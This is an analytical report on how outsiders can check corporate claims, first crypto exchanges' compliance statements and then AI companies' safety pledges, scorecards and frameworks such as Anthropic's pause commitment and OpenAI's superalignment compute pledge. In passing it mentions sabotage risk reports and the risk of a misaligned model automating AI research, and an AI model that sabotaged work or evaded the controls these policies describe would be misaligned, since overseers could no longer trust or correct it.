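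NYDFS's *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (2023) describes a transaction monitoring system that could not keep up with the company's growth. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions. It told the regulator it could clear them by the end of February 2022, hired more than a thousand contractors, and reported in April that the backlog was gone. But in March, its own reviews had found serious problems with some contractors' work. An outside audit firm then sampled alerts that three contractors had cleared and found that more than half failed a quality check. Coinbase did not tell the regulator about these problems until July.

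The April report gave a false picture of how much work Coinbase had properly finished, though NYDFS did not accuse the company of lying. Even a licensed exchange that cooperated with its regulator could make an unreliable compliance statement. NYDFS discovered the problem within months because it already had the power to demand reports.

Ireland's central bank announced a fine of €21,464,734 against Coinbase Europe, a subsidiary of Coinbase, on November 6, 2025, subject to confirmation by the High Court. Software faults had left more than 30 million of Coinbase Europe's transactions without proper monitoring over 12 months, about 31% of its total for that period, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). Coinbase Europe took almost three years to finish checking them and then sent the authorities 2,708 reports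 of suspicious transactions. It admitted the breaches. Coinbase blamed inadvertent coding errors, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025).

Kraken, another American exchange, has paid smaller penalties. In November 2022 it paid OFAC about $362,000 over apparent violations of sanctions on Iran. In February 2023 it paid the SEC $30 million, without admitting the allegations, over a service that paid customers for locking up their coins. The SEC sued Kraken again in November 2023 for operating as an unregistered exchange, and dropped the case in March 2025, a month after it dropped its similar case against Coinbase.

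| Exchange | Claim | What investigators found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | It had left the US market (2015) | Thousands of American accounts could trade in 2018 | Strong: guilty plea |
| OKX | Its policy barred Americans (from 2017) | They traded over $1 trillion | Strong: guilty plea |
| KuCoin | It had no American customers (to an investor, 2022) | It had about 1.5 million American users from 2017 to 2024 | Very strong: guilty plea with agreed facts |
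| Coinbase | It had cleared its backlog of alerts (to NYDFS, 2022) | Much of the sampled work failed a quality check | Strong: consent order |
| Kraken | It did not allow trading from New York (2018) | New York's attorney general suspected that it might | Weak: referral to a regulator |

KuCoin also accepted in its agreed statement of facts that prosecutors would have proved the facts in the indictment, including that it gave the investor false figures. A guilty plea without such a statement establishes the offense but not necessarily every detail in the charging document.

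### Thirteen exchanges chosen in advance

Much of what appears in this table still depends on which cases prosecutors chose. An exchange that truthfully said it excluded Americans would have given them little reason to investigate, so it would be missing from the table.

A New York inquiry provides a small sample of exchanges that were not selected by outcome. In April 2018 the state's attorney general sent questions to 13 major exchanges. Davis Polk's *The New York AG Weighs In On Virtual Currency Exchanges* reports that nine answered and the other four declined, saying they did not allow trading from New York. The attorney general referred three of those four, Binance, Kraken and Gate.io, to NYDFS for possibly operating illegally in the state, according to BloombergQuint's *Three Crypto Exchanges May Be Operating Illegally, N.Y. Says*.

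Three of the four exchanges were referred, which is a high proportion, but a referral only indicates suspicion. Even if all three suspicions were correct and the four were a random sample of exchanges making this claim, a 95% confidence interval for the share making it falsely would run from 19% to 99%, so the claim could be usually true or almost always false. The nine exchanges that answered do not narrow this range, because they had not used this reason to decline.

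### Why penalties do not rank the exchanges

The penalties are hard to compare because they partly reflect how much business each exchange did with Americans. OKX had to pay about ten times as much as Coinbase paid New York, but 83% of OKX's total was forfeiture, which depends on the money involved in the offense. KuCoin's forfeiture of $184.5 million equals the fees it earned from American users. An exchange that told the same lie but attracted fewer Americans would have forfeited less.

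Counting penalties would be just as misleading. NYDFS found Coinbase's problems by examining it as a license holder, and unlicensed exchanges did not undergo such examinations. Coinbase's backlog was also large partly because its system produced alerts, while an exchange that does not look for suspicious transactions builds up no backlog. BitMEX filed no suspicious activity reports from its launch in 2014 until at least September 2020, and KuCoin had never filed any with FinCEN by the time of its plea.

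The offenses also differ in seriousness. Coinbase Europe failed to monitor part of its business properly, then later reported what it had missed. OKX let customers trade for about five years without identifying themselves, and employees later helped some of them get around the checks. A table that recorded "one anti-money-laundering penalty" for each would leave out most of what a customer or bank would want to know.

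Enforcement also varies by country and year. In *Central Bank of Ireland Fines Coinbase More Than €21 Million*, Rusch (2025) warned exchanges that other countries were likely to remain vigilant while the US government reduced its oversight of crypto. An exchange with customers mainly in the United States may therefore have a cleaner record after 2025 than one that operates in Ireland, even if its controls are worse.

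### General language and concrete facts

General compliance language did little to distinguish these exchanges from one another. KuCoin said it followed all applicable laws while serving Americans illegally, and its chief executive wrote in 2021 that it kept "a close eye on the regulation changes" in its markets. Coinbase gave similar assurances. Five companies are too few to calculate a useful likelihood ratio for such language, but they give no reason to think the ratio is far from 1.

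Facts about who ran each exchange, and under whose supervision, differed much more:

| Exchange | Legal base | Where staff worked | US registration during the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | Seychelles | Several countries, including the US | None with the CFTC |
| OKX | Seychelles | Singapore, China and the US, among others | None with FinCEN |
| KuCoin | Seychelles, Cayman Islands and Singapore | Singapore and China, among others | None with FinCEN |
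| Coinbase | Delaware | Mainly the US | New York licenses |
| Kraken | US | Mainly the US | Registered with FinCEN |

Outsiders can look up registrations and licenses, usually for free. Coinbase has also had to publish audited accounts since it listed its shares in 2021. Kraken was privately owned in the years covered here and did not have to publish audited accounts, so published accounts distinguish the two groups less clearly than registration does.

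The division is partly circular because prosecutors charged OKX and KuCoin with failing to register, which makes the lack of registration the offense itself as well as a predictor of it. Being unregistered also doesn't disprove an exchange's claim to have no American customers, because an exchange that really excluded Americans might not need to register. To learn whether registration predicts anything else, a checker would need a separate outcome, such as whether an exchange lost customers' deposits. FTX lost deposits despite having a real headquarters, licensed subsidiaries and audits.

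A license also covers only the company that holds it. OKX had an American affiliate, OKCoin, that was registered with FinCEN, but the company that ran the main exchange was not. Someone who confirmed only that "the OKX group" had a registered business would not have learned whether the main exchange was registered.

Companies can lie about concrete facts too. BitMEX's founders told a Hong Kong bank that Shine Effort was an information technology company owned by one of them. BitMEX actually owned it and moved more than $100 million through its account. The bank reviewed the account periodically, but the false statements continued until at least October 2018.

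The best public evidence against the three offshore exchanges came from their own advertising. BitMEX promised on its website in 2015 that customers did not need to give their real names. An account affiliated with OKX wrote in about 2022 that identity checks were "not mandatory", and KuCoin told American users the same thing in an April 2022 tweet quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prominent Global Cryptocurrency Exchange KuCoin And Two Of Its Founders Criminally Charged*. These statements did not prove that the exchanges had American customers, but they showed that the exchanges had no sound basis for claiming to have none, because they did not require customers to identify themselves.

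A checker could also have tried to open an account, as at Binance. In November 2022, a customer in New York opened one at KuCoin from an American internet address without giving a name. A successful attempt through a VPN would be weaker evidence, because it might show only that the user had fooled the exchange. Coinbase also allowed VPNs, and NYDFS criticized it for not fully accounting for them in its controls.

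KuCoin's plea agreement requires it to stay out of the US market for at least two years. The agreement defines a "U.S. User" to include anyone KuCoin suspects of being in the United States who cannot or will not prove otherwise. Each year, an outside consultant must test whether these users can trade and whether KuCoin blocks known American internet addresses. The claim that KuCoin has no American customers is therefore much easier to test than it was in 2022, although the agreement requires the consultant to send the results only to KuCoin and the prosecutors.

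## Scoring AI companies on their pledges

Outsiders who check AI companies' pledges rely mainly on the companies' own publications, and several groups have used these to make scorecards. They break each pledge into questions, award points for the answers and add them up. Readers can then compare many companies at once, though the totals depend heavily on what earns a point.

### How the White House pledges became 30 questions

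The most detailed scorecard comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. It scores 16 companies on the eight commitments. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The pledges filled only three pages and did not define what would count as keeping them. The researchers therefore took 30 phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to employees who need it. Each of the other commitments became two to seven indicators.

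A company earned a point for an indicator if the researchers found a company document, publicly available by December 31, 2024, that met the criterion. Otherwise it scored zero. Some criteria were strict, such as the one for protecting model weights, which required the company to describe controls on the weights themselves and not just good general cybersecurity.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, or four points out of 30, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The results section of the published paper gives an average of 53.3%, which matches the companies' total of 256 points out of a possible 480. The abstract gives 54%, and the paper's web page gives 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, according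 to the abstract.

### How OpenAI earned 25 points

The longer edition of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a reason for every score. OpenAI's points break down as follows:

| Commitment | Points | Why OpenAI lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Attack its own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 of 3 | None lost |
| Share information about risks | 4 of 4 | None lost |
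| Protect model weights | 2 of 3 | No evidence of a program against insider threats |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | None lost |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | None lost |
| Report publicly on its models | 5 of 7 | No full account of limitations, no list of appropriate uses |
| Research risks to society | 3 of 4 | No mention of a trust and safety team |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Its public education fund was too narrow |

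Companies lost some points over fine distinctions. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of the "trust and safety team" that the pledge named. OpenAI had also launched a $2 million fund for AI education with Microsoft, but it received no point for this because the fund's description covered what AI can do and left out AI's nature, limitations and impact. None of the 16 companies earned that point.

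Other points were easy to earn. OpenAI received two points for sharing information because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members share information about risks through it. The researchers did not know what OpenAI had shared there. OpenAI received its point for advancing safety research because of its safety framework, which is a policy document.

Two checkers disagreed about OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, cites independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that the program excluded problems with OpenAI's models. The later scorecard gave OpenAI both points because the company had expanded the program to include model issues. Either the program changed or the two checkers read its rules differently.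 Stein-Perlman also thought the pledge was so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems arguably complied with it.

The same article repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. That report could not have lowered OpenAI's red-teaming score, because the researchers did not use press reports and scored a different model, o1.

### What a zero means

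A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

This ambiguity matters most for model weights, because a company that discloses how it guards them could help thieves. Meta and Nvidia both scored zero, but either could be protecting its weights without publishing how. Even a direct question may not settle the matter. When the Brennan Center asked about this commitment, Google replied that it keeps its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. It also described industry coalitions but did not explain who could access the weights.

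Points can be just as hard to interpret, because companies received some for pledges that did not apply to them. Companies whose main models produce no audio or images, including Anthropic, received all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's score falls from 80% to 77% (20 of 26). Palantir received the same four points, plus three automatic points for protecting weights because the researchers did not regard it as a developer of frontier models. Those seven points were half of its total of 14. On the remaining 23 indicators it earned seven points, or 30%, compared with its official score of 47% in the longer edition.

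The decision about Palantir also explains a contradiction in the published paper, which gives the average score for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17%) without Palantir's automatic points and 11 of 48 (22.9%) with them. Including those points also reduces the number of companies that scored zero from 11 to ten. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 18%, so 17% is the better figure to quote.

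Weighting changes the results too. Each indicator counts equally, so the commitment to public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than three times the weight of the commitment to reward outsiders, with two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

The researchers acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting promised disclosure, but they think it fair to score what companies disclose. The companies made their pledges in public and said they supported transparency. Earning public trust was also one of the pledges' three stated aims, and the public has little basis for trust if it cannot find out what companies did. The researchers also point out that at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that the others could say more about their security without helping thieves.

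Meta claimed that releasing material about its models to the public met the pledge on information sharing. The researchers counted this as public reporting but not as information sharing, which they took to mean passing on information that was not already public.

Their defense is strongest for the seven indicators on public reporting, because there the companies promised disclosure itself. The companies earned 64% of the available points on these seven and 50% on the other 23. Readers would learn more from these two figures than from the single average of 53.3%.

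### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment instead of a fixed points system. The summer 2026 index is the fourth from the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance.

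Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
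| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Four companies fell and only Meta rose, but a change of letter can reflect a very small change in score. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C because a C+ begins at 2.3. If all seven experts graded a domain and one of them had put OpenAI a full letter higher in it, the overall score would have risen by

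1 / 7 / 6 ≈ 0.02,

which would have taken OpenAI to the boundary. The test also changed between the two editions. A new expert joined the panel, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and on military use of AI. Some of the lower grades may therefore reflect a harder test or a different panel, even if the company's conduct stayed the same.

No company got better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

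### "An unreliable proxy"

In its index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. In the institute's view, this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is an overall judgment, not a count of promises kept and broken. It also relies partly on the companies' positions on legislation. A company that praises safety in public while opposing a safety law may be hypocritical, but it can still keep every promise in its own safety framework. The institute also does not identify companies whose commitments were a reliable guide, so readers cannot tell what those three did differently.

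OpenAI and Google DeepMind also came second and third in the index overall, so a fairly good grade doesn't show that a company's statements are reliable, at least in the institute's opinion. Anthropic came first even though it was among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause development.

### How much the grades can bear

Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. If a company publishes excellent safety research but has no credible plan for controlling very advanced AI, one expert might give it a B for existential safety and another a D after reading the same evidence. The institute allowed this so that experts could emphasize what they thought most important, and it acknowledges that this makes grading less consistent.

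The institute also keeps the individual grades confidential. This may make the experts more candid, but it prevents outsiders from calculating how far they agreed. A domain grade of C could mean that everyone chose a C or that some chose an A and others an F. Critics can still grade the companies themselves, because the institute publishes the evidence it gave the panel.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Its views influenced what the index counts, though that does not make the grades wrong. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another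 is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a company could oppose the ban and still share a great deal of information. The institute lists that statement among its own projects on the same page as its press release for the winter index, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

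The four companies that did not answer the survey also received the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or the experts may have marked them down because there was less evidence to read. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Unlike Wang and her colleagues, the institute did not assess how companies protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Its choice is fairer to a company that keeps quiet for good reasons, but it leaves one of the most important safeguards out of the grade.

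Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights for anyone to use. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit for indicators such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, since a developer loses most of its control once the weights are public. But the institute also criticized Mistral for not publishing a full safety framework, and a developer of open models could publish one as easily as any other developer.

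### The pledges on elections

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord with eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content in elections. A third check, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), examined how these companies reported on their progress. The center asked companies in letters about both the accord and the White House pledges, but this analysis covers only the accord.

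The companies had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, a progress page on the accord's website that September, and the center's request in December. About 85% of them gave the senator some information. Fewer than half contributed to the website, and 12 answered the center. Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

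The center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress", and used the company's best rating from the three rounds. If a commitment did not fit a company's business, the center marked it as not applicable. For instance, it did not expect the chip designer Arm to have rules about what people post. Marking a commitment as not applicable is better than giving automatic points, which Anthropic and Palantir received on the White House scorecard.

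The Brennan Center's ratings measure what companies wrote about themselves. The center explains in a separate note on its method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), that it assumed good faith and did not use outside information to verify their claims. "Met" therefore means that a company gave a sufficiently full account of what it had done. The lowest rating covers both companies that did nothing and companies that did not reply.

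Silence is stronger evidence of a broken pledge here than it was for most of the White House pledges, because the signatories had promised to be open about their work. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists "transparency to the public" among the commitments. A company that ignored all three requests and published nothing elsewhere had broken that promise, regardless of what it did about deceptive content.

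Scorers can treat the same fact differently. Stability AI, which makes image generators, told the Brennan Center that it belonged to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes labels showing where an image came from. The center found this insufficient because Stability AI did not describe anything it had contributed. The company had earlier received a point on the White House scorecard, partly for working with the same group. Both decisions are defensible. The White House pledge was to work with industry peers, and joining a group is at least a step toward that. The center wanted to know what the company had done as a member.

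### Earlier words and later conduct

None of these scorecards tests whether a company's wording predicts what it does later. The 16 companies on the White House scorecard signed essentially the same text, so the wording cannot explain why one scored 83% and another 13%. Size and resources may explain part of the gap. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include some of the world's largest technology companies, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Large companies can afford to document their work, but membership itself also earned points. The researchers scored only companies that had signed, so their results cannot show whether signatories behaved better than other companies.

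They also gave credit for things that companies were already doing. Their automated search covered everything from the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, and some evidence was older. Salesforce earned its point on protecting children for its role in a task force, for which the researchers cite a source from 2019. That was four years before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it. Wang and her colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they do.

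The AI Safety Index is more promising because it covers companies whose published policies differ, but it combines words and conduct in one grade. A company gains credit for signing a voluntary code as well as for testing its models. Comparing grades in separate domains partly avoids this problem. The current harms domain is based largely on tests of how safely a company's models behave. Anthropic received a B- for both its safety framework and current harms, and Mistral received an F for both. Meta did better on its framework (C-) than on current harms (D-), while Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms.

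The grades in the two domains roughly match, but experts from the same panel assigned both at the same time, and a company's reputation could have influenced both grades. Both also describe the companies in June 2026. Testing whether good wording comes before good conduct would require grading policies from an earlier date, then having people who had not seen those grades assess what each company did afterwards.

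## Following individual AI safety commitments over time

The scorecards grade each company at a single date. Following one promise from its first wording to its outcome takes longer, but it shows when a company changed its position and what reason it gave.

In each of the ten commitments below, a company publicly promised to do or refuse to do something, and by early December 2026 the deadline had passed, the promise's trigger had occurred, or the company had changed the promise. No company appears more than three times. These criteria do not depend on whether the company kept its promise, but many other promises would also meet them, and these ten are among the best known. The share of these promises that companies kept is therefore not an estimate of how often they keep their promises in general.

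| Commitment | Due date or trigger | What happened | Company's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2018): not to pursue AI for weapons | Standing ban | Google removed the ban in February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI | Revised |
| OpenAI (July 2023): 20% of its computing power for one safety effort | Over four years | The team reportedly got far less, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | The work would continue across the company | Broken |
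| Google (July 2023): a report on each significant new model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | The report appeared on April 16 | The release was experimental | Kept late |
| Anthropic (September 2023): stronger safeguards for models that might help make weapons of mass destruction | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic activated them | It could not rule out the risk | Kept |
| Anthropic (September 2023): pause if safeguards fall behind | A model that needs safeguards Anthropic lacks | Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Revised |
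| OpenAI (December 2023): release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Each release | New rules in April 2025 let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival lacks safeguards | The risk may change when rivals release such systems | Revised |
| Meta (May 2024): publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Meta published it a week early | None needed | Kept |
| xAI (May 2024): publish a safety framework | February 2025 | A draft appeared on time and the full version in August | The first text was a draft | Kept late |
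| Anthropic (February 2026): a Risk Report every three to six months | August 24, 2026 | The second report appeared on August 14 | None needed | Kept |
| OpenAI (restated August 2026): act if capabilities outrun safety and alignment | Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the model | It missed the company's standard | Kept |

### Promises to publish a document

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the fairest sample because 16 companies made it in the same words and with the same deadline, the AI summit that opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. METR's 2025 list of published frameworks includes ten of the 16. Nine of those ten, including Meta, met the deadline.

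The tenth, xAI, posted a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline too and published its full framework on August 20, 2025. The public can learn very little about how a company handles risk from a draft that applies to none of its current models, though a lenient checker could count the draft as keeping the promise.

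The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), more than a third of the companies that signed, had no framework on METR's list well after the deadline. Some may consider their models too weak to need one, though writing a framework costs little compared with training a model.

Whether Google reported late on Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on what counts as a release. Its White House pledge covered "all new significant model public releases". Google opened the model to subscribers on March 25, 2025, and to free users a few days later, but didn't publish the first model card until April 16. Since members of the public were already using the model in March, calling the card three weeks late fits the pledge better than calling it early. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would come once the model was generally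 available. By that standard the card was early, because general availability came in June. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the same release.

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models. It published the second one ten days before the six-month deadline. Anthropic's log of policy changes shows that it had relaxed the rules for these reports five weeks earlier. A report may now describe the risks as of an earlier date, in this case July 15. Anthropic must also now show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It kept its promise to publish, but it may have reduced the number of insiders who could notice if the public version left out something important.

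The log also records smaller promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of its published safety goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the short interval led to rushed work.

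### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort over the next four years. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI said it was integrating the group into its wider research.

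The promise was hard for outsiders to check, even though it gave a percentage, because they did not know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. According to Fortune, even the team did not know how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. The company could have provided an equal share each year, or very little until the fourth.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time it made the promise. If the company's capacity has since grown tenfold, the promised amount is now 2% of the total. OpenAI may well have spent that much on similar research elsewhere, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The table counts the pledge as broken because OpenAI offered the resources to a particular team and dissolved that team after ten months. A coder who thought the promise covered any research on the problem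 would have to record "not established".

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The 2025 version required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests could not show that a model was well short of this threshold, the policy required Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

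Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not make that case, and the company activated ASL-3 when it released the model in May 2025. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) calls this the first time a lab publicly strengthened its safeguards under its own framework. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says it implemented them at reasonable cost.

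Outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, but they cannot inspect the security measures that protect the model weights from theft, which are the other half of the standard. Anthropic narrowed that half on May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard already did not cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. A new footnote also excluded theft by anyone inside the company who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, the people best placed to steal them. Anthropic called the revision minor. The commitment counts as "kept" under the text in force on release day, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the previous version.

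In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Its May 2025 policy dropped that commitment. The policy left the details of ASL-4 to "a future update" and promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached it. This promise is weaker because it lets the company put off deciding on the safeguards until it is about to train the model.

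### The pause commitment, line by line

The commitment to pause was the best-known part of Anthropic's policy. The 2023 announcement said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to a British government initiative, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

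The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24, 2026. It compares with the previous version as follows:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" | Weaker |
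| Training | "we will pause training" if the required security is not ready | Anthropic will delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too | Weaker |
| Models already in use | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if nothing else works | No equivalent | Weaker |
| Theft by foreign states | A requirement at the highest threshold for automated AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry | Weaker |
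| Rivals without safeguards | In a footnote: "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | In the introduction: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | More prominent |
| Help with known biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Same |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models | Stronger |
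| Outside review | A yearly check of procedures | The same check, plus public review of some Risk Reports | Stronger |

The old text was less strict than people believed. Its explicit sentence about pausing training covered only the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic said it had met by May 2025. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4, so the promise to pause for more dangerous models was based on the general statement of purpose.

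The footnote about rivals had also broadened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, traces it back to the first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who read the footnote therefore knew that the pause was conditional more than a year before the change.

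Even so, the 2026 revision changed the policy's substance as well as its presentation. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if rivals do. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. The old policy kept the safeguards in place in that case. Under the new one, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or "strong evidence" that every relevant competitor has contained the risk. If three companies have comparable models and one of them is careless or secretive, neither condition holds, so Anthropic has not promised to wait.

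Under the outcome definitions used here, this commitment counts as revised, not broken, because there is no public evidence that Anthropic had trained a model that required a pause. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, though. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to acceptable levels. The new policy removed both the threshold and the commitment to make that case, although a Risk Report may contain some of the same analysis.

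Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing can keep its risks below the company's thresholds. Anthropic did not withdraw its signature by removing the pause from its own policy, so a checker should keep the Seoul promise on the list as a separate commitment that no event has yet tested.

### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

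The other large labs had made similar promises. In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those at "high" or lower. It rewrote the framework in April 2025, adding that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in AiNews).

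OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is the easiest condition to check. OpenAI will have broken the new promise if it lowers a requirement for this reason without announcing the change.

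In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions. The February 2025 version described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made much the same change a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because its original promise was more prominent.

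In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. According to Axios, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded in 2026 that all four companies had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds. Anyone who compared only the current policies would miss this change, because the companies would still look much alike.

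### Bans on military use

Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. The list included weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed it in February 2025, citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead.

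OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the US military's research agency develop cybersecurity tools. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now seek to work with the military.

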